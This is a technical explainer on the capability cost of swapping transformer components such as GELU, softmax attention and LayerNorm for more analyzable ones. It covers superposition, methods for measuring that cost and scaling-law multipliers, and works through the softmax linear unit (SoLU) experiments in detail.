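# The Capability Cost of Replacing Transformer Components with More Analyzable Ones

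## The parts of a transformer that resist analysis

A transformer is the type of neural network used in nearly all large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, produces a probability for every possible next token. Anyone who has the model can inspect all of its weights and intermediate numbers, but it is hard to work out from them how the model computes its answers. The field of mechanistic interpretability attempts to do this. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

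Transformers are hard to analyze partly because of their activation functions, softmax attention and normalization layers. Researchers have replaced or removed each of these components to make models easier to analyze. Such a change is a *substitution*. Its *capability cost* is the performance the model loses compared with an equally well-tuned standard model given the same compute. Researchers usually measure performance by *loss*, the cross-entropy on unseen text in nats per token. This is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the next token in the text, so lower is better.

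### One token's path through the model

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation model. Most language models today keep only the half of its design that predicts text from left to right.

The model first looks up a vector for the token, called its embedding. This vector had 512 entries in the original base model and can have tens of thousands in large models. The embedding is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. The token then passes through a stack of blocks (96 in GPT-3). In each block, an attention layer brings in information from other tokens, and then an *MLP layer* (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately through a wide hidden layer. After the last block, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into a score, or logit, for each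 token in the vocabulary, and these scores become the probabilities.

The residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues build their method on this fact. Layers read from the stream and write to it by matrix multiplication. If everything in between were also linear, an analyst could multiply out the matrices and get a list of separate contributions, each traceable from an input token to an output logit. This works completely for a transformer with no blocks, whose embedding and unembedding matrices multiply into a single table of which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Real models contain nonlinear components that interrupt this expansion in different ways.

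### Softmax attention

An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel, eight in the original base model, whose outputs add together. For each token, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, the softmax function turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values:

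$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V, \qquad \text{softmax}(s)_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Language models set the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, so no token can use information from the tokens after it.

Once the attention weights are known, the rest of the head is linear and fairly easy to analyze. The weights are harder to analyze, for two reasons. First, $e^s$ is positive for every finite score, so every visible token gets some weight. If a head scores one token at 8 and a thousand others at 0, the high-scoring token receives about 75% of the weight and the others about 0.025% each. Those small weights may matter together even though none matters alone, so the analyst cannot give a short and exact list of the tokens the head used. Second, the weights share a denominator,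 so the weight between two tokens also depends on the scores of all the other visible tokens.

### GELU and SwiGLU in the MLP layer

MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. In the original design the layer was

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\max(0,\;xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2$$

Each hidden unit is a *neuron*, and the original base model had 2,048 of them per layer, four times the width of its residual stream. ReLU, the function max(0, *z*), outputs exactly zero for any negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged. For a given token, an analyst can therefore remove every inactive neuron, and the rest of the layer is linear.

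Later designs gave this up. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, proposed a smooth relative of ReLU, which had lower error in their tests on images, speech and text:

$$\text{GELU}(z)=z\,\Phi(z)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. GELU equals zero only at *z* = 0. At −1 its output is about −0.16, at −2 about −0.05, and only for strongly negative inputs does it become negligible. A neuron that looks "off" may still be adding a little to the residual stream, and so may thousands of others. The function also falls before it rises, so that inputs of −1 and −0.5 give almost the same output (−0.159 and −0.154), and it is curved everywhere, which means that even an active neuron does not respond in proportion to its input.

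Many current models use SwiGLU instead, one of several gated layers that Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested:

$$\text{MLP}_{\text{SwiGLU}}(x)=\big(\text{Swish}(xW)\otimes xV\big)W_2, \qquad \text{Swish}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol ⊗ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The layer has three weight matrices instead of the older layer's two, so Shazeer cut the hidden width by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep parameters and computation constant. Like GELU, Swish gives small negative outputs for negative inputs (about −0.27 at −1). Each neuron's output is also now a product of two quantities that both depend on the input. A positive output can come from two positive factors or two negative ones, and the analyst has to know which.

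Going back to ReLU would allow an exact simplification of the layer for one token at a time. The whole layer would still be nonlinear because different neurons are active on different tokens, so the matrices cannot be multiplied into a single matrix that works for every token.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Normalization layers keep the numbers in the network at a steady scale, which stabilizes training. The original transformer normalized the stream itself after every addition. GPT-2 and most later models instead normalize a copy each time a layer reads from the stream. The standard form is LayerNorm:

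$$\text{LN}(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of *x*, ⊙ is again entry-by-entry multiplication, and γ and β are learned vectors. (In practice a tiny constant inside σ prevents division by zero.) Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the subtraction of the mean and got comparable results in less running time:

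$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)=\frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i^2}}\odot\gamma$$

Most of LayerNorm is easy to analyze. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by γ are fixed linear operations, and both can be merged, along with β, into the weights of the next layer. Dividing by the standard deviation σ cannot be merged this way, because σ is different for every token. RMSNorm drops the mean subtraction but still divides by a value that differs for every token.

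With RMSNorm, components' contributions to the residual stream no longer simply add, because the divisor depends on all of them. Through the divisor, almost every component affects almost every later one. Suppose one component writes (3, 0) to a two-entry stream and another writes (0, 4). RMSNorm with γ = 1 divides the sum (3, 4) by 3.54, so the first entry becomes 0.85. Without the second component, the divisor is 2.12 and the first entry becomes 1.41, although the component that wrote it has not changed.

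Direct logit attribution, a common technique, estimates how much one component directly adds to a logit by holding the final LayerNorm divisor fixed. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) checked these estimates for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model, by subtracting each head's output from the residual stream and recording the real change. With the divisor held fixed, the estimates were off by 49% of the average effect.

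### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

An exact breakdown into neurons would help little if people couldn't interpret the neurons. Analysts hope to find *features*, which are properties of the input that the model represents internally, such as whether a passage is base64 (an encoding that looks like random letters and often appears in web addresses). *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes a neuron in a one-layer model that fires on base64 text and makes further mixed-case fragments more likely. There is some reason to expect individual neurons in MLP layers to match features, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons special directions. The residual stream has no special directions, because one could rotate it and adjust the surrounding matrices without changing the model's behavior.

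In language models, though, a neuron rarely matches a single feature. A *polysemantic neuron* responds to several unrelated features. For example, one neuron in an image model responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws.

The leading explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks. In the smallest case, a single number stores two features, the first as a positive value and the second as a negative one. A ReLU applied to the number recovers the first feature, and a ReLU applied to its negative recovers the second. The scheme fails when both features are present, because they cancel. But if each occurs independently on one input in a hundred, they coincide on only one in ten thousand, so the network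 can store an extra feature with few errors. When a network with two dimensions was trained on five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, it arranged their directions as a regular pentagon. When features were present all the time, the networks represented only as many as they had dimensions and ignored the rest.

Superposition is a hypothesis about why neurons are polysemantic, and some researchers now doubt how extensive it is. A network with fewer features than neurons could still spread each feature over several neurons, and a neuron that looks polysemantic may track a single concept that people do not recognize. If features are merely spread out, a substitution might align them with neurons without reducing capability.

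If superposition is real, forcing each neuron to represent fewer features should make a model less capable, because the same number of neurons can then represent fewer features in total. Many features of language are rare. Elhage and colleagues give the example of people with a modest public presence, who come up less than once in a million tokens. A network that must give every feature its own neuron will drop many of these rare features and predict the corresponding text less well. In the toy models, a penalty on hidden activity removed superposition but raised the loss. *Softmax Linear Units* made a first attempt at full language models, with an activation function that made neurons look cleaner but left the models performing like standard ones 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues took this as what superposition predicts, though optimization problems could produce a similar deficit.

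This capability cost may be avoidable, because the argument applies to a fixed number of neurons, whereas capability cost compares models at equal compute. In a standard MLP layer, more neurons require more compute, because the model computes every neuron for every token. Mixture-of-experts models weaken this link by running only some groups of neurons on each token. If a model computed only the neurons that actually fire, it could split a polysemantic neuron into several monosemantic ones without using more compute, which is why Elhage and colleagues think competitive models without superposition remain plausible. The argument also doesn't cover the other components. Estimating what a model loses without LayerNorm's division or softmax's many small weights requires experiments.

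### Circuits

A *circuit* is the subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a particular behavior. The best-known small example uses two attention heads. Suppose a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again. A head in an early layer, which always attends to the previous token, records at the position of "Curie" that "Marie" came before it. At the second "Marie", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, uses this record to attend to "Curie" and raises the probability that "Curie" comes next.

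Someone who looked only at the induction head would see it attend to "Curie" and predict the output correctly, but would not know how the head found the right place. An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what the model computes, not just a computation that gives the same output.

Superposition also makes circuits harder to trace. Where features overlap, so do the weights that connect them, and some apparent connections are only by-products of the overlap. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes these by-products as a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to explaining the circuits in a whole model.

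### Training from scratch, conversion and sparse autoencoders

Developers can replace a component before training a model. All the features then form around the new component, and the comparison with a standard model is clean, but the experiment requires a full training run, or two if no matching standard model exists. Developers can instead use *conversion*, which means replacing the component in a trained model and then training it further. Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 this way, using 300 steps of further training for the smallest version and 800 for the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Removing all the normalization layers at once damaged the models irreparably, so the researchers removed them one at a time.

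Converting a trained model takes far less compute than training a new one without the component, and it may be the only practical route when the component is needed to keep training stable. Baroni and colleagues expect training without normalization from the start to work only for small models. A converted model also keeps much of the original's internal structure, so it can stand in for the original, though with caution because the two are not identical. But its features formed while the old component was in place, and brief further training may not reorganize them.

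The main alternative to substitution leaves the model alone and trains a second model to explain it. The most common kind is the *sparse autoencoder*. It takes the activations *h* of one layer, expands them into a much longer vector *f*, and rebuilds the activations from that:

$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e), \qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d$$

Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of *f*, typically $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i|$. The penalty pushes most entries of *f* to zero. Each entry is a candidate feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is its direction in the original layer. Because *f* is longer than *h*, the method can in principle separate more features than the layer has neurons, as superposition requires.

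A sparse autoencoder does not reduce the model's capability, because the original model runs unchanged, but its explanation of the model may be wrong. The reconstruction is inexact, nobody knows beforehand how many features to look for, and the autoencoder may divide the activations in ways the model does not use, so its features need separate tests of faithfulness. It also leaves obstacles to analysis between layers. A feature in one layer still affects a feature in the next through a normalization step, which researchers usually handle by treating the divisor as constant. Removing LayerNorm makes that approximation unnecessary, so some substitutions are useful even to people who rely on sparse autoencoders.

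## Measuring what a substitution costs

To measure how much a substitution reduces capability, researchers train a standard model and a modified one under the same conditions. They tune the standard model, match the two models' compute, and train both at several sizes. They then compare the models' losses, task performance, and speed in training and in use. An error at any of these steps can be as large as the reduction itself.

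*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt dozens of published changes to the transformer in one codebase and compared them with a 223-million-parameter baseline. Most brought no meaningful improvement, although the original papers had reported gains. Most of those that did help were minor, added parameters or computation, or were first developed in that codebase. Bugs are an unlikely explanation, because the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct. The team concluded that the benefit of a change often depends on the implementation and the task. A finding that a substitution doesn't reduce capability may depend on them too.

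### Tuning both models

Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate (the step size of each update) and the batch size (the amount of text processed per update). Developers have spent years finding good ones for standard transformers. If a researcher copies them to a modified model, part of the measured drop in capability may come from unsuitable settings rather than the new component. Carefully tuning the modified model but comparing it with a weak baseline can hide a real drop.

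A common error is to train the modified model with hyperparameters tuned for the baseline. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) compared several replacements for the MLP layer, all using the learning rate, weight decay and warmup found by a search on a standard SwiGLU model. Elhage and colleagues also gave their modified models the baseline's settings. This probably puts the new component at a disadvantage, so a good result is more convincing than a bad one.

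Small models need the most tuning. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 million to 268 million parameters with many randomly chosen configurations. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. No regular relation between size and loss was visible with 4 configurations per size. It became visible with 64 and accurate only with 256. That is a lot of runs, but the smallest models train in under an hour on a single GPU.

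Narang and colleagues kept settings fixed because they held that a useful change should not need special ones. They tested this choice by trying 25 new configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies one block repeatedly. Only 2 beat the first attempt, and the best lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the baseline's 2.182. Fixed settings are reasonable for judging whether a component can be dropped into an existing recipe. But measuring capability cost means comparing equally well-tuned models, so both need a similar tuning effort.

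For a conversion, the fair baseline is the original model trained further on the same text for the same number of steps. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of the extra training with the effect of the substitution.

### Matching compute

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs) and often estimate it as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes about two operations per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. The estimate leaves out the attention scores, whose cost grows with the length of the text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared it with a full count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the full count was between 1% lower and 10% higher.

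Equal parameter counts do not guarantee equal compute. In Narang and colleagues' tests, a mixture-of-experts model had almost three times the baseline's parameters but needed only 5% more operations. The Universal Transformer had 84 million parameters, well under half the baseline's, but needed 3.6 times as many operations as the baseline. When a substitution adds weight matrices, researchers usually narrow the layer to compensate, as Shazeer did for gated layers.

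In November 2026, Wang, Zhu and colleagues published a protocol for comparing architectures in *ArchSpace*. They measure a model's size in training FLOPs per token instead of parameters, which avoids most of these problems. They also require both models to use the same training data, validation text and tokenizer. The tokenizer matters because losses per token aren't comparable when the tokens differ in length.

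### Training at several sizes

The capability lost to a substitution at one model size may differ at another. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained ten architectures at a range of sizes and found that the best one can change with scale. The gap between two architectures can also widen. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded transformers, needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach a modest loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The ratio between an older and a modern transformer design stayed about the same at all scales. Replacing one component is more like changing between transformer designs, but a researcher can only confirm that the ratio stays stable by training at several sizes.

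In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated Narang and colleagues' exercise with newer modifications. They trained 19 modified models and a baseline at 1.2 billion parameters, all with the same data and settings, and scored them on 12 tasks. Seven modifications were indistinguishable from the baseline, six looked worse and six looked better. Only two of the improvements remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. At 3 billion parameters, one of those two failed to train, breaking down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 in all three attempts. That modification had moved a normalization layer, so its failure is relevant to anyone planning to remove one.

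Nine other modifications finished training at 3 billion parameters, and each still helped or hurt as it had at 1.2 billion. The ranking of the seven promising ones changed considerably. This suggests that an experiment at 1.2 billion parameters can show whether a change helps or hurts, but not which of several similar changes is best. Even whether a change helps is uncertain, because Zhao and colleagues trained only one baseline at 3 billion parameters. If that baseline happened to perform worse than usual, all seven would have looked better than they are.

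### IsoFLOP comparison

In an *isoFLOP comparison*, researchers train models of several sizes with the same compute budget, giving each as many tokens as the budget allows. With 10<sup>19</sup> FLOPs, a 200-million-parameter model gets about 8.3 billion tokens and a 400-million-parameter model gets half as many. Models that are too small or too large for the budget do worse, so a plot of loss against size forms a valley. Hoffmann and colleagues did this for nine budgets and fitted a parabola to each valley, using its lowest point to estimate the best model size for that budget.

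To compare two architectures, the researcher finds the lowest loss each reaches across model sizes and takes the difference, so each is measured at its own best size. A comparison at a single size can overstate the capability lost by using a component that works better in a larger model trained on less text.

The parabola is only an approximation. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) identifies systematic errors when the actual curve is asymmetric or the chosen sizes are not centered on its lowest point. The second problem is a particular risk for a new architecture, because nobody knows its best size beforehand.

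Wang and colleagues use five budgets, from 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPs, and offer three levels of thoroughness:

- Train one modified model per budget with the baseline's best settings (5 runs).
- Try four to six model sizes per budget, again with the baseline's learning rate and batch size (20 to 30 runs).
- Also tune the learning rate and batch size at every size. With the suggested grid of 16 combinations, this takes 320 to 480 runs.

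The level of the protocol that uses the least compute suits changes that leave the model much like the baseline, but it is little help in judging a substitution that alters how the model trains. The next level requires training a one-billion-parameter model on about 150 billion tokens, then on 10 billion more with longer texts. Wang and colleagues compare models only after the learning rate has finished decaying, because rankings can reverse during the decay.

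### From a loss gap to an effective size multiplier

Two runs of the same model with different random seeds end at slightly different losses. Narang and colleagues trained each model five times for an eighth of the full schedule, and the baseline's loss had a standard deviation of 0.005 nats. If both models vary that much, a gap of less than about 0.014 nats between one run of each is within two standard deviations of zero. A researcher who expects a small increase in loss therefore needs several seeds.

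A gap in nats is also hard to interpret. The *effective size multiplier* translates it into model size: it is the size of the standard model that would reach the same loss, divided by the modified model's actual size. The translation needs a *scaling law*, a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts loss from size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues proposed

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

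*E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is that due to limited training data.

Suppose a modified model with *N* parameters has a loss Δ higher than a standard model of the same size trained on the same data. We want the size *N′* at which a standard model would do equally badly. With the data held fixed, *E* and the data term are the same on both sides and cancel:

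$$\frac{A}{N'^{\alpha}}=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\Delta \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \frac{N'}{N}=\left(1+\frac{\Delta\,N^{\alpha}}{A}\right)^{-1/\alpha}$$

Hoffmann and colleagues' fit has *A* = 406.4 and α = 0.34. At 1.5 billion parameters, the size term is 0.308 nats. A loss gap of 0.03 nats raises it to 0.338, so the multiplier is (0.308/0.338)<sup>1/0.34</sup> = 0.76, and the modified model performs like a standard one 24% smaller. At 50 billion parameters, the size term is 0.094 nats, so the same gap raises it by about a third. The multiplier falls to 0.44, and the modified model performs like a standard one 56% smaller.

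| Loss gap (nats) | Multiplier at 1.5 billion parameters | Multiplier at 50 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

The gap in nats therefore has to shrink with scale to keep the multiplier from growing. The figures for 50 billion parameters are extrapolations, since the largest models in the fit had about 16 billion.

Using other published constants can change the result slightly or substantially. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a figure and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their refit has *A* = 482.01 and α = 0.3478, which gives multipliers of 0.77 and 0.44 for the 0.03-nat gap. Their *B* is five times the original value, but this doesn't affect the multipliers because the data term cancels. Elhage and colleagues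 used a different scaling law, under which 0.01 nats was worth roughly 5% of model size in most cases. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, it is worth 9% at 1.5 billion parameters and 26% at 50 billion. Comparing multipliers from two papers therefore requires checking which scaling law each used.

The formula itself may also be too simple. Wang and colleagues fitted a version with one more exponent:

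$$L(N,D)=E+\left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) uses the same form to compare transformers with a newer recurrent design. On Wang and colleagues' two baselines, the simple formula's average error against the best measured losses was 0.48% and 0.62%, and the extended formula's was 0.13% and 0.11%. At a loss of 3 nats, an error of half a percent is 0.015 nats, half the gap in the example. The data term no longer cancels in the extended formula, so the multiplier also depends on the amount of training data.

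Published constants are good enough for a rough estimate. For a measurement, it is better to train standard models of several sizes with the same data and code, then interpolate to find the size whose loss matches the modified model's.

Developers usually train smaller models on less text, but holding the data fixed makes little difference to the compute estimate. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants and their optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard model with both size and data reduced could match the modified one using 23% less compute at 1.5 billion parameters and 59% less at 50 billion. With the data fixed, the savings are 23% and 56%.

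### Testing downstream tasks

Loss is an average over all tokens, so it may rise only slightly when a model loses an ability that few tokens depend on. Zhao and colleagues found two examples among changes to softmax attention. Replacing softmax with a sigmoid, which computes each attention weight separately, raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered average task accuracy by 16 percentage points. Rescaling the scores before the softmax raised the loss by 3.0% and lowered accuracy by 6 points. In Narang and colleagues' tests, a variant called transparent attention raised the loss from 1.838 to 1.874 and lowered the score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, from about 71 to 54.

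By contrast, Lourie and colleagues assume, based on earlier work, that models trained on the same data with equal loss have equal capabilities, even when their architectures differ. Zhao and colleagues' results do not strictly contradict this, because the losses were not equal, but a 16-point drop is hard to reconcile with a loss gap of 2.4%. The mismatch occurred mostly with changes to attention. Among changes to the residual connections, the models that did badly on tasks also had correspondingly higher losses. Task tests therefore seem most important when replacing softmax, though skipping them for other components would be risky.

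Task scores are noisy as well. Zhao and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points in the 12-task average across three baseline runs, and they treat gains below about 0.5 points as noise. Single benchmarks can vary more. Narang and colleagues' ReLU and GELU models ended with the same loss but scored about 71 and 76 on SuperGLUE. Testing many variants also raises the chance of at least one false alarm, which is about 62% for 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold.

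### Timing training and inference

Two models with equal FLOPs can take very different amounts of time to run. For example, engineers have written highly optimized GPU code for softmax attention that avoids storing the full table of attention weights. An experimental replacement may be slow only because nobody has optimized its code in this way. Schug points out that current chips are optimized for dense computation, so the FLOPs saved by sparse layers do not translate directly into savings in time.

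In an extreme case reported by Narang and colleagues, a model with a layer that looks up a few entries in a large memory should have needed only slightly more computation than the baseline. An inefficient implementation raised it to 35 times the baseline's, and the model trained at 0.25 steps per second instead of 3.50. In another model, a more elaborate output layer lowered the loss slightly but made training 36% slower.

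It is therefore useful to report the loss gap both at equal FLOPs and at equal training time with current code. The gap at equal FLOPs is closer to what the component could achieve with better engineering, while the gap at equal time is what a developer would see now. A scaling law can convert slower training into added loss. If a substitution slows training so that a 1.5-billion-parameter model gets through 27 billion tokens instead of 30 billion in the same time, Besiroglu and colleagues' constants imply an extra loss of about 0.012 nats.

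Inference speed needs to be measured separately. A model processes many prompt tokens at once but generates its answer one token at a time, and generation speed often depends more on how fast the chip can fetch the weights than on how fast it does arithmetic. A substitution can therefore slow generation without slowing prompt processing, or the reverse.

### Scoring the gain in analyzability

There is no accepted unit for how easy a model is to understand. Researchers mostly use one of three scores.

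In *blinded ratings*, people interpret neurons without knowing which model they come from. At each of five model sizes, Elhage and colleagues took 60 neurons from a standard model and 60 from a modified one. For each neuron, a rater spent one or two minutes on about 20 text passages where it fired strongly, and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. This criterion is partly subjective, which makes ratings from different studies hard to compare. One of the three raters accepted about 20% of the standard model's neurons, and the other two about 40%. Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in the method, because a neuron whose strong firings fit one rule can also fire weakly on unrelated things.

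*Circuit size* is the number of components or connections in the part of a model that performs a particular task. Researchers isolate this circuit by disabling the rest of the model. A smaller circuit is easier to study. Comparing the sizes of two circuits is fair only if both perform the task equally well, and the comparison covers only the tasks that researchers chose to test.

The *accuracy of automated descriptions* is a measure that uses language models instead of human raters. One model reads examples and writes a description of what a neuron responds to. A second model uses the description to predict the neuron's activity on new text, and the score is how well the predictions match the actual activity. This makes it practical to check thousands of neurons, including their weak activations, but an accurate description of when a neuron fires does not explain how the rest of the network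 uses its output.

Researchers need to measure the loss in performance and the gain in interpretability on the same model, because both can change with size. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, the gain in interpretability ratings was much smaller at 64 layers than at 40 or fewer. Schug measured performance on models of up to 4 billion parameters trained on general text, but studied interpretability in a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories, so the results don't establish how interpretable the larger models are. Researchers also need to measure both on the same version of a substitution, because an adjustment that recovers the lost performance may do so by undoing the gain in interpretability.

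The substitution is worthwhile only if the modified model is easier to understand than a standard model with the same loss. If the modified model performs like a standard one 24% smaller, a developer could train the smaller standard model instead, which might itself be easier to analyze.

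## Softmax linear units in place of GELU

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried to make neurons easier to interpret by replacing GELU with a function they called the softmax linear unit (SoLU). With an extra LayerNorm after SoLU, models of up to about 50 billion parameters had almost the same loss as with GELU. But that LayerNorm may also have reintroduced superposition in a place that the team's interpretability test did not cover.

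### How SoLU favors single neurons

GELU is close to *z* times sigmoid(1.7*z*), where the sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Each neuron's output depends only on its own input. SoLU uses a softmax over the whole layer instead of the sigmoid:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)=x\odot\text{softmax}(x)$$

Here *x* is the vector of inputs to all the neurons in the layer for one token. The softmax values sum to 1, so the neurons compete, and a neuron with a large input suppresses the others. Elhage and colleagues give three examples with four neurons:

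$$\begin{aligned}
\text{SoLU}(4,1,4,1)&\approx(1.91,\;0.02,\;1.91,\;0.02)\\
\text{SoLU}(4,0,0,0)&\approx(3.79,\;0,\;0,\;0)\\
\text{SoLU}(1,1,1,1)&=(0.25,\;0.25,\;0.25,\;0.25)
\end{aligned}$$

In the first example, the weak inputs start at a quarter the size of the strong ones and end at about one-eightieth. In the second, a single strong input stays almost unchanged. In the third, four equal inputs each shrink to a quarter of their original size.

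The second and third examples show why SoLU should discourage superposition. If a feature represented by a vector of length 4 has its own neuron, the vector is (4, 0, 0, 0) and its length after SoLU is 3.79. If the feature is spread equally over four neurons, the vector is (2, 2, 2, 2) and its length falls to 1. The next matrix receives a much larger vector when the feature has its own neuron, so training should favor aligning features with neurons.

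Real layers have thousands of neurons, so an input must be larger to have this effect. In a layer of 3,072 neurons where all the other inputs are 0, an input of 4 gives an output of only 0.07, while an input of 11 gives about 10.5.

SoLU does not restore ReLU's exact zeros. Softmax values are always positive, so a neuron outputs zero only if its input is zero. SoLU also makes each neuron's output depend on every other neuron in the layer, the same property that makes attention weights hard to analyze. SoLU can help an analyst only if the neurons' meanings become clear enough to make up for this.

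### Performance with and without an extra LayerNorm

On its own, SoLU had a high capability cost. The models performed like standard ones 30–50% smaller, and larger models lost more than small ones. Elhage and colleagues doubted that companies would pay such a price, and they looked for a way to remove it. They found that it nearly disappeared when they put a LayerNorm directly after the activation function:

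$$f(x)=\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x))$$

They trained this version at sizes from 10 million parameters (1 layer) to about 50 billion (64 layers), with each model roughly four times as large as the last. The effective size multiplier stayed between 0.95 and 1.05, and was 1.01 for the largest model. In most cases the loss gap was at most 0.01 nats, out of a total loss of 1.6 to 3 nats. Gaps of that size are within the variation between random seeds that Narang and colleagues measured.

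The comparison could be unfair in either direction. The SoLU models used settings from earlier standard models, so tuning might have improved them. But they also had an extra LayerNorm that the standard models lacked, and this could lower the loss by itself. The match in loss therefore reflects both changes together and doesn't show how SoLU would affect the loss if both models had the extra LayerNorm.

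The team also tested the models on seven sets of tasks: LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), ARC and OpenBookQA (science questions), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation), MMLU (exam questions), TriviaQA and arithmetic. Most scores were similar, but the SoLU models were better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA. A network that had to drop rare features would be expected to do worse at trivia, but there was no systematic trend across the tasks, so the TriviaQA result is only weak evidence that the SoLU models dropped such features.

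SoLU slowed training by less than 1% with suitable GPU code, because the softmax takes little computation compared with the matrix multiplications. In a large model, the neurons of one layer are usually split across several chips, and a softmax over all of them would require extra communication. Elhage and colleagues therefore computed the softmax and the LayerNorm separately on each chip, so that neurons competed only with others on the same chip. In informal tests, this made no substantial difference to performance or interpretability.

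### The blinded rating of 660 neurons

Three of the paper's authors used the blinded ratings described above to test whether neurons in the SoLU models were easier to interpret. They rated 60 standard and 60 SoLU neurons at each of five model sizes (1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers), plus 60 neurons from a 16-layer control model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU, for a total of 660.

In the models with 1 to 40 layers, replacing GELU with softmax linear units raised the share of neurons judged interpretable from about 35% to about 60%. With 240 neurons of each kind, a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 40-layer model had about 12 billion parameters, so the effect was not confined to tiny models.

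In the 64-layer model, the share of interpretable neurons was 42% with SoLU and 33% without it, a difference of about five neurons in 60, which chance could easily produce. Elhage and colleagues suggest that larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater can't identify in two minutes. If so, neurons should also be harder to interpret in larger standard models, but the interpretable share hardly changed in those. The other explanation they mention is that something about depth or optimization weakens SoLU's effect, which would be a more serious problem for using it in large models.

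The control model scored about halfway between the standard and SoLU models, which suggests that the LayerNorm alone produced about half of the improvement. But 60 neurons are too few to measure this well, and the LayerNorm could have contributed anywhere from almost nothing to nearly everything.

All three raters accepted about 60% of the SoLU neurons, so the improvement was largest for the rater who had accepted only about 20% of the standard ones. This rater was less willing than the others to ignore weak firings.

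The team also explored the SoLU models informally and found neurons they had not been able to find in standard ones. They had made almost no progress in interpreting the first MLP layer of any standard model, but in SoLU models they could easily interpret many neurons in the early layers. Some of these neurons join fragments into words, such as one that fires on "ing" when it completes "Trending". Others recognize a token in a particular context. Three neurons fire on the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and none of them fires on it in English. In the middle layers, one neuron fires on numbers only when they count people. Near the output, neurons turn words back into tokens. One fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely to come next, as in "stragglers".

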